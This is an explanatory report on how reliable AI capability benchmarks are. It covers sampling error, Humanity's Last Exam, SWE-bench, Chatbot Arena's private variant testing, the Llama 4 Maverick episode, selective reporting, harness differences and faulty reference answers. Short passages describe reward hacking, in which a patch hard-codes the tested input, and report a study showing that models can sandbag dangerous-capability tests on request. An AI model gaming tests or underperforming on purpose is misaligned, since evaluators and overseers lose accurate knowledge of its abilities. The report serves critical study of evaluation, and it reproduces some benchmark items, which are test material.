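# How Reliable Are AI Capability Benchmarks When Companies Compete on Them?

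## What is a benchmark score, and what depends on it?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers, companies and customers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks in the news today test large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models take in text, and often images, and produce text or computer code. The companies that sell them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, usually publish a selection of a new model's scores when they announce it.

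An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. Each item has a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers treat as correct. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, marks the model's response as a pass or a fail. The harness is the software around the model during the test, including its tools, prompts, time limit and computing budget. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score.

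A benchmark score is usually the percentage of attempted items that a model passed, and it carries sampling error as an opinion poll does. If a model would pass a share p of all tasks of some kind, its score on n of them, drawn at random, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a model at 80% on a 500-item benchmark, that is 1.8 percentage points, so a lead of a point or two over a rival may be luck. Benchmark makers often give readers no way to tell. Reuel and colleagues examined 24 leading language-model benchmarks in 2024 and found that only four came with scripts to replicate the results, and no more than ten reported repeated runs or statistical significance. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues collect this and many other findings in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

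### A question about hummingbirds

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, organised it because older tests had become too easy. Leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. At that level a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them.

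One sample question in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the body, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The model must give the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

A question could enter the exam only if several of the leading models of the day failed to answer it correctly. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went forward to review. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews from people with graduate degrees in the field. In the second, organisers and trained experts picked the final set. The contributor also had to supply the reference answer, here a single number, and a written justification. A $500,000 prize fund, which included $5,000 for each of the fifty best questions, helped attract specialists.

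The model receives the question with a standard instruction to reason first, then give a final answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. Another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks the final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. A miscount scores zero even if the model's reasoning about the anatomy is sound, and because the answer is a number, a lucky guess earns full marks. About a quarter of the exam's questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and these are easier to guess.

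When Humanity's Last Exam launched in early 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% and its o1 model 8.0%. Phan and colleagues warned that the scores were low partly because they had removed questions that current models could answer, and that small changes near zero meant little. Calibration error, roughly the typical gap between how sure a model claims to be and how often it is right, was perhaps more informative. For o1, it was 83 percentage points. Phan and colleagues also forecast that models might pass 50% on the benchmark by the end of 2025.

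The organisers also keep a held-out set of questions that neither model developers nor the public can see. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably learned the public ones. A held-out set does not protect against wrong reference answers, and experts dispute some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

### A bug in an algebra program

Many practical tasks have no single correct answer. Two programmers may fix the same bug with quite different code, so *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) runs tests to check whether a fix works. It takes both tasks and tests from real software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. Users report bugs there as "issues", and programmers submit fixes as "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code that often include new tests to show that the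 fix works.

The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests for each candidate before and after the human fix, and discarded tasks that would not install or run properly and tasks where no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of them. It concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra, whose kernS function turns typed text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that kernS crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)" because the code referred to a variable before giving it a value. The model being tested receives this report and the whole codebase as it was before the fix. Across SWE-bench, the average codebase has about 438,000 lines and the average human fix changes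 33 of them, so much of the work is finding where to make the change.

The model then produces a patch, a list of lines to change. The harness applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. The fail-to-pass tests check the repair. In the SymPy task, the human programmer had added a line to check that kernS now turns "(2*x)/(x-1)" into the right expression. The pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass after it, check that the patch has broken nothing else. If any test fails, the task counts as failed. The original human fix is the reference answer, but the grader never compares the model's patch with it. The fix was used earlier to show that the tests can be passed. About 60% of SWE-bench tasks have only one fail-to-pass test to check whether the model has repaired the fault.

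The tests are hidden from the model during the run, but the projects and the human fixes are public, and the model may have been trained on both. Hiding the tests therefore does not make them a held-out set.

When Jimenez and colleagues first ran the benchmark, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. A simple keyword search chose which files the model saw. When the researchers instead gave it the files that the human had edited, the same model resolved 4.8%. Later harnesses, which let a model search the code and work in several steps, made far more difference. On a 300-task subset called SWE-bench Lite, OpenAI found GPT-4 listed at 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. A score therefore measures a model and its harness together, and two companies that use different harnesses have not run the same test.

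SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after 93 software developers had screened the original benchmark for unfair tasks. The developers also estimated that an engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the 500 tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Timings like these can be used to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in time taken by a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. If a model completes nine in ten of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes and one in ten of those that take a day, its time horizon is the length in between at which its success rate crosses 50%. Unlike a percentage score, a time horizon has no maximum, but to estimate it testers need tasks long enough for the model to fail.

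Useful benchmarks are getting harder to supply. SWE-Bench Pro, a successor with longer tasks, was meant to leave room for improvement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro too, because many of the tasks are faulty.

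### Who acts on the scores

AI companies are the most visible users of benchmark scores. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks across the 112 releases that included any. Of these benchmarks, 38.5% appeared in a single release and 63.2% in only one company's announcements, so a buyer could not use most of them to compare different companies' models from the announcements alone. A few were widely used, including GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and AIME 2025, from a mathematics competition for American school pupils. SWE-bench Verified was also widely used for a time, a "standard metric" in the words of OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*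 (2026). Baack and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks in these announcements serve more to tell a story of progress than to allow comparison. They looked only at press releases and company blogs, so their count leaves out benchmarks that companies reported only in technical documents or did not publish.

Good scores are worth money to AI developers. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles.

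It is less clear how far customers follow the scores. In the same review, researchers repeatedly say that benchmarks help to attract customers and investors, but these statements describe the purpose of the marketing and don't show that it works. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 corporate decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success with AI were productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Firms use these measures to judge a tool once they have it. They could still use a benchmark table to choose which two or three models to try first, and the survey figures don't cover that choice.

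Very large sums are at stake. In November 2026 Anthropic made the biggest stock-market debut on record. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*, put the offering at 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81 billion. The company had already committed to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, and it was not profitable under standard accounting rules. A company in that position needs customers and investors to keep believing that its next model will be better than the last.

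It would be a mistake to credit the valuation to benchmark scores. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, looked for product information in the prospectus and found few concrete figures. One was the title's claim that a task costs customers about 40% less with the newest model than with the previous one. The rest of the prospectus was mostly about revenue, losses and governance. If scores matter to investors, it is most likely because a strong launch brings in customers, but nobody has measured how much revenue comes from this.

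The evidence is firmer for safety decisions, because OpenAI has described how it uses benchmarks in making them. Its Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for tracking whether a model is becoming capable of catastrophic harm. In 2024, the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of the framework's "Medium" risk level for model autonomy, and OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests for it. The company runs such tests before, during and after training. When it later reported faults in SWE-Bench Pro, it repeated that benchmark results "inform" its deployment and safety decisions, and that flawed results can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. But OpenAI has not claimed that a benchmark score alone has ever led it to release or hold back a model.

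A company's incentive to correct a score that is too low depends on how the score is used. In a launch post, a low score reduces the company's sales, so there is a reason to find and correct the error. The same error in a safety assessment can make a dangerous model look harmless, and correcting it only creates trouble for the company. Regulators now face this second problem too, because under the European Union's AI Act, as Eriksson and colleagues describe it, benchmarks will help determine which general-purpose models count as a "systemic risk".

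### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its usual wording in 1997: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A benchmark score is useful because models that do well on the test also tend to do well at the work it is meant to represent. When money and reputation depend on the score, developers have a reason to take any step that raises it, including steps that don't make the model better at that work.

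The mildest way for a company to make its model look better is to run many benchmarks and publish only the ones on which the model does well. Every number in the announcement may be accurate, but a reader who takes six good results as typical of the model may be misled, because they don't know how many poor results the company left out.

Training towards the test changes the model itself. In the mildest form, developers train the model on the test's format. Eriksson and colleagues point to research on language models tuned for multiple-choice questions, and to recipes for high scores that circulate online. The most serious form is contamination, in which the model trains on the benchmark's own items and answers. This can happen by accident when those items are on the public web. In either case the score accurately records how the model did on these items, but it no longer predicts how the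 model will do on others. Some training of this kind is useful, because a developer who wants a better SWE-bench score may well build a model that is better at fixing bugs. The score misleads only to the extent that it has risen faster than the skill.

When a model exploits the grader, its score is wrong even for the item being graded. In the SymPy task, for example, a patch that recognised the exact text "(2*x)/(x-1)" and returned the expected expression would pass the new check, but every other input that caused the crash would still cause it. The model cannot see the check, but the bug report contains the same example, so the check would not be hard to guess. Researchers call it cheating or reward hacking when a model scores by getting round the task instead of doing it.

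A similar result can occur without trickery. In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, which the review describes, an image classifier detected collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy by spotting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. These were visible in most of the positive images. When the images with chest drains were excluded, the classifier's performance fell by more than 20%.

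A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another. Held-out questions expose a model that has memorised the public ones, but they don't stop a company from leaving bad results out of its announcement or close a loophole in the grader.

Eriksson and colleagues looked for the causes in how the field rewards people. Their review covers about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They found that careful evaluation earns too little credit for the effort it takes. A new model that tops a leaderboard gets published and noticed, while work on test data has low status and describing a model's weaknesses does little for its makers. One of the studies, by Orr and Kang in 2024, describes a competitive culture in which people increasingly treat AI research as a sport. Commercial interests add to this, since many benchmarks come from industry and focus on tasks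 with a high economic payoff more than on ethics or safety. Academics are also less able to act as a check, as industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, according to one study in the review.

The review is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It draws on a search that started from one well-known critical paper and followed citations outwards, and it includes only publications whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks. Because it excludes papers that introduced a benchmark or used one without trouble, it cannot show what proportion of published scores is misleading, and it gives no such estimate.

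Developers can also have a reason to want a low score, if a high one would bring regulation or delay. Deliberately underperforming on a test is called sandbagging, and in 2024 Weij and colleagues showed that it is technically easy. They prompted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so without doing much worse on harmless tests.

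## How can a company get a flattering score without breaking the rules?

A company can raise its published score without improving its model or reporting a false number. Before a launch, it chooses which version of the model to test, which benchmarks to publish, and how much software and computing power to give the model during the test. Companies often have good reasons for these choices, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a choice was made to raise the score.

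### Picking the best of many variants

Developers often finish training with several candidate models, or variants, that differ a little in style and skill. On most benchmarks, nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tried. Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes on models' answers, is a partial exception because outsiders can collect some of the evidence. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later took the name LMArena, and is now a company called Arena.

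A visitor to the site types a request, reads the answers of two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena calls this a battle. There is no reference answer. Because some models face stronger opponents than others, Arena ranks them with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also common in sports and computer gaming, rather than by the share of battles they win. In this method, each model i has a strength π_i and beats model j with probability π_i / (π_i + π_j). Arena's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

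These ratings have sampling error. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

A developer could see the scores of its unreleased variants on Arena in private and then release only the one that had done best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and the team began the study after one of these models appeared in fewer battles than they had expected. Unreleased models take part under invented names, so the team also collected 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in March, shortly before the company released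 its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the small startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Including Arena's separate leaderboard for images, Meta had 43.

Choosing the highest-rated variant raises a company's score even if all the variants are equally good. Each rating reflects the model's true strength plus luck in the votes, and the highest of many ratings usually belongs to a model that had good luck. If the luck follows a bell curve, the best of two equal variants will on average score 0.56 standard errors above their true level, the best of 10 about 1.5, and the best of 27 about 2.0. The winner of 27 therefore gains about 22 points by luck alone if each variant gets 1,000 votes, and about 13 if each gets 3,000. A lead of 22 points means winning 53% of battles instead of 50%. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move a model past several rivals.

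Singh and colleagues tried this on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is correct, since identical models can differ in score only by chance, but a company that keeps the higher score still benefits from the noise. The team then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both finalists in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

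The possible size of the gain is disputed. Arena criticised a simulation in which testing 20 variants added 100 points. The main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* now gives about 50 points for 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 for 10. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena replied that such results depend entirely on how much variation the researchers assume. The arithmetic above supports Arena on this point, since a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, while a gain of 50 from 20 variants requires only about 27. Arena's own simulation, using identical models and real Arena data, produced a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The standard error formula gives 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of the gain from luck alone.

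Arena also points out that the gain from lucky selection fades as new votes come in. Votes cast after the release didn't influence which variant the company chose, so a rating based only on them would, on average, include no such gain. If Arena pools old and new votes, the gain shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. A variant that gained 22 points by luck on its first 1,000 votes would keep about 7 of them after 2,000 new votes and about 2 after 9,000. The effect is therefore greatest just after a launch, when the model has few new votes and its announcement is still news.

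Real differences between the variants don't shrink in this way. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and luck adds a standard error of 11. The top scorer will then appear to be about 46 points above the average variant, and about 35 of those points will remain after any number of new votes. Arena sees this as a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the voters' favourite may not be the best model for other work. The programmer Simon Willison notes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (2025) that bulleted lists and answers of a certain length tend to do better with Arena's voters.

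### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. The version that quickly took second place on Arena, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had not released to the public. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the public version to the leaderboard. By 12 April the public version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025), which cautioned that the score differences between models were often marginal.

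Meta may have kept to the letter of the rules. Heise noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* that Arena did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry as experimental. But LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, had published a policy limiting the leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied a more serious accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmarks. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

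When critics accused Arena of letting companies cherry-pick, it answered that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This rule prevents a company from advertising one variant's score while selling another, provided somebody checks that the two variants are the same. But the company can still look at the scores before deciding which variant to release. Willison made this objection at the time and asked Arena to show how many variants each company had tried and what the rejected ones had scored.

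### Unequal access

Singh and colleagues also argued that private testing was an unstated privilege of a few large developers. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had capacity for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, though the nine presumably include four that Cohere entered for the study. These figures weaken the charge of favouritism. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, so a small laboratory could easily have read the old policy without realising that this was allowed.

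Taking part in battles also gives developers data. A developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every request visitors send to the model, while one whose model runs on another company's computers can ask for only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models. LMArena countered that open models received 40.9%, and that the researchers' figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the total.

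The researchers and LMArena disagree about how Arena should choose which models to show. On the busiest days in the researchers' sample, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for a model from Reka. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a website, but it also gives the leading companies more information about what voters ask and like.

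To measure how much this information helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, with Arena battles making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge instead of human voters. The copy with no Arena data beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in 23.5% of comparisons, the 30% copy in 42.7% and the 70% copy in 49.9%, a relative gain of 112% over the copy with none. Scores on MMLU, the older academic test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena data to 64.4% for the 30% copy and 65.9% for the 70% copy, so the training seems to have helped mainly with the kind of request that Arena's visitors send.

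LMArena objected that ArenaHard has a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. The objection is fair because, although ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's rankings (98.6%), the correlation could weaken once a developer trains specifically on Arena data. Repeated requests also suggest that the data is valuable, because a company with a large sample of one month's requests has already seen part of the next month's test. Of the requests Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January 2025.

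### What Arena allows now

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants anonymously, see the results in private and withdraw a variant before the test is complete. Arena also shares conversations from these tests with developers to help them improve their models. If a developer later releases one of the variants, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has "enough fresh votes", but the policy doesn't specify a number. LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* required 2,000 fresh votes, but only when more than 10 models had been tested in parallel. The current policy also doesn't explain whether Arena drops the votes from the private test or pools them with the new ones, which makes a difference, as the arithmetic above shows.

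The rules are stricter about cases like Maverick. A company that wants a leaderboard score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers choose a system prompt, a standing instruction that shapes all of a model's answers. The current version doesn't mention this option.

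Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena's battles, though Arena's public list of retired models included only 47. A model's rating can become misleading if visitors' requests change after it stops competing. Arena now shows each model's rank with the range of ranks consistent with the confidence intervals, so readers can see when a lead may be due to luck. It still doesn't show how many variants a company tried before choosing the one on the leaderboard.

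### Picking the benchmarks

When a company announces a model, it chooses which benchmark results to report. Suppose two models are equally good overall and their makers run the same 20 benchmarks. Each model will score higher on about ten, because of luck or small differences in skill. Each company can then publish an accurate table in which its own model leads on every benchmark listed.

Companies' announcements from 2025 had so few benchmarks in common that a company could have reported only the ones that flattered its model. Baack and colleagues found that most benchmarks appeared in only one company's announcements. Even the most popular, AIME 2025, was in only 46.8% of the releases they analysed. The tenth most popular was in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. If companies had chosen independently of one another, two releases picked at random would both have included AIME 2025 only about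 22% of the time.

Some of this variety has legitimate causes. The sample includes models that produce text, images, audio and video, which need different tests. Companies also have to replace benchmarks that have become saturated. The figures therefore show how much freedom companies have to choose benchmarks, but not how often they use it to hide a weakness.

Companies also choose which category to list a benchmark under. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A customer who compares two companies' "reasoning" results may therefore be comparing a programming test with a science test.

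Some companies write the tests as well. Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had wholly or partly created and then used to evaluate its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. OpenAI highlighted 10 of its own. A new ability may have no suitable test yet, and the company building the model is often the first to need one. But a company that writes its own test can choose tasks that suit its model. No benchmark in the whole collection measured safety or bias, although companies often report such results in separate technical documents.

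### Picking the harness and the budget

Companies that report the same benchmark may have tested their models in different ways. An early example involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with funding from OpenAI. The answers are numbers or other exact expressions, so a program can check them. When OpenAI announced o3 and o3-mini, it gave two FrontierMath scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. For o3-mini at its high setting, OpenAI reported 32% when the model could use the programming language Python to help with the calculations. Epoch AI ran the same model with its own testing software and got 11%.

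Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, or tested the model on a different selection of the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, later said that OpenAI's run had given the model far more time to reason than ordinary users could get. With this extra time, o3-mini often caught its own mistakes. The higher score was therefore evidence of what the model could do with much more time to reason, while a customer could expect something nearer the lower score. The headline figure for o3 also misled Glazer about its general ability. He had expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to do very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but the similar o3-mini could solve few if any recent Olympiad problems.

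The models in this example are long out of date, but harnesses still make a large difference. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) ran several models on SWE-Bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* tested every model in the same simple harness, Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and also tested OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent.

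| Model | CAIS, simple harness | CAIS, Codex | Developer's own report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |

In the companies' own reports, GPT-5.4 scored 4.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. On the simple harness, Claude scored 6.2 points higher. Each score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so chance may explain part of either gap, but it can't plausibly explain why GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, gained almost 15 points in Codex.

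The simple harness doesn't necessarily give the true ranking. A developer can build its harness and model to work together, and if most customers use them together, they need to know how the combination performs. A shared harness is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but those conditions may suit one company's models more than another's. Companies also don't always get higher scores in their own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's test than in Anthropic's.

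Many models now also have an effort setting, which controls how much computing they use to reason before they answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that models on the same leaderboard can be tested at different settings. On 25 September 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to its text leaderboard at "high", xAI's Grok 4.7 at "xhigh" and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at "max". Two days earlier, it had added the same Claude model to a web-development leaderboard at "max". In October, it added Claude to the search leaderboard at "medium" on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at "max". Each company defines its own settings, so even two models at "high" may not use similar amounts of computing. Arena does print the setting beside the model's name, and for some entries it adds the harness. Without that information, customers might expect a cheaper setting to deliver results that only the most expensive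 one can.

Hardware can affect coding scores too, because the model has to run programs during the test. A correct program may fail if it needs more memory or time than the tester allows. CAIS gave each task 8 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory, with up to 100 minutes for the model's work and another 100 for grading. It published these details because hardware may influence the results, though it did not measure by how much. A company that uses a larger machine and allows more time can avoid some of these failures and report a higher score than an outside tester would get with the same model.

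## Why do the hardest question sets contain so many faulty questions?

Even if a company tests its model fairly and publishes every result, the score is unreliable when many of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, as they are on the hardest benchmarks. A question is faulty if its wording, reference answer or grader contains a mistake, so that passing or failing it is weak evidence of the model's ability. Estimates of the faulty share of biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam range from 18% to 29%. FrontierMath's makers eventually found errors in 42% of its problems.

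Hard questions are hard to check because few people can solve them, and those who can need a long time. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). A reviewer solving each problem independently would need just as long. Even published problems can stay wrong for months. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a formula that made no sense in the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems. Apparently nobody had told the problem's author about the error before the post's writer noticed it.

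Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam had far less time. They did not have to verify an author's full justification if doing so would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, pointed out this rule in an analysis that *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025) quotes.

Contributors could win prize money only with questions that models had failed. A model might fail a question because it was hard, or because the contributor had supplied a wrong answer to an ordinary question, and the contributor might not know which.

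*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from the exam that may have got in this way. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up a language model. A fast "draft" model proposes the next words, and the main model accepts each one with probability min(1, p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give the word. The question asked how often the main model would accept a word if the two models were identical. The contributor's answer was less than 100% of the time, because chips run the two steps slightly differently and introduce rounding errors. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, because in theory p equals q and the main model accepts every word. A model that knew the theory would have been marked wrong on the original question, making the question look difficult.

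### How a filter collects mistakes

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 candidate questions, of which 50 have wrong reference answers. The organisers test the questions on current models, which solve 90% of the 950 sound ones and never match the wrong reference answers to the other 50. If the organisers keep only the questions that the models missed, they keep 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. This filtering alone raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to 34%.

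In general, if a share q of the candidates is faulty and the models solve a share a of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

The effect is stronger when the models are better. In the example, the faulty share rises to only about 10% with models that solve half of the sound questions, but to 84% with models that solve 99% of them. If organisers keep using stronger models to find harder questions, most of the questions in their test will eventually be faulty, unless they also get better at checking answers.

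Human review after the filter has to catch nearly all the faulty questions to undo this. If reviewers catch half of the 50 and reject no sound questions, 25 of the remaining 120 questions are faulty, or 21%. To get back to the original 5%, they would have to catch 45 of the 50.

For Humanity's Last Exam, about 13,000 questions from 70,000 attempts passed the filter. If every faulty question passed, the filter multiplied the faulty share by about five, so an error rate of 5% among the submissions would have become about 27%. This estimate is rough because each rewording of a question counted as a separate attempt. Rewording may also have added faults, since models are likely to fail ambiguous questions.

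Models sometimes make the same mistake as the question's writer. The filter then removes the question because the models appear to have solved it. Most of the faults that get through therefore lower scores.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse found the errors after testing its own agents on the exam's biology and chemistry questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse then audited the 321 text-only questions in these subjects with independent experts and Crow, a literature-search agent. Published research supported about half of the reference answers and directly contradicted 29%, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. For the other 20% or so, the verdict depended on interpretation.

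One of the questions asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The reference answer was oganesson, of which scientists have only ever made five atoms. Chemists predict that it would be a solid, some doubt that it is noble, and papers on the Earth's noble gases do not count it as terrestrial matter. Another question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The reference answer was one hour, but FutureHouse and an outside expert read the American pharmacy standard as applying that limit only to vials and requiring ampoules to be used immediately.

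Other verdicts rest on weaker evidence. One reference answer was that adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, feed on nectar. FutureHouse could not find a good source for this. It cited a study of the stomachs of dead insects from the wider group, which found aphids and sometimes pollen but no nectar. That makes the answer doubtful but does not prove it wrong. FutureHouse also had an interest in treating published papers as the standard of truth, because its products search them.

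The exam's makers responded by checking biology, chemistry and health questions themselves. They reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers and said this was normal for such difficult material, since doctors, for example, often disagree about complex cases. The figure would have been 25% if they had flagged every question that even one expert objected to.

The choice of rule makes a big difference. Suppose three experts check a sound question, and each has a 5% chance of objecting by mistake. At least one will object 14% of the time, but two or more will do so less than 1% of the time. A majority rule prevents most false alarms, but it also misses real faults that only one of the three knows enough to notice, and these may be common in very specialised subjects. The makers' looser rule gives a figure just below 25.3%, the bottom of FutureHouse's range. About 7 of the 11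 percentage points between the two estimates may come from the counting rule. The rest could come from using different questions, or from asking experts rather than searching the literature.

If qualified people dispute a benchmark question's reference answer, a model can lose a mark for a reasonable response, even when the reference answer is defensible. The makers had told reviewers that each question should have one objectively correct answer.

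Zhai and colleagues, who work for the Chinese technology company Alibaba, examined all 2,500 public questions. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and the author's justification. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and the team compared their answers with the reference. Alibaba's own experts then approved 668 questions as written. Two outside teams independently proposed corrections for those that seemed repairable, and Alibaba's experts chose between the proposals or combined them. This produced 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remained uncertain, in some cases because the experts disagreed or the team lacked the specialist knowledge to judge them.

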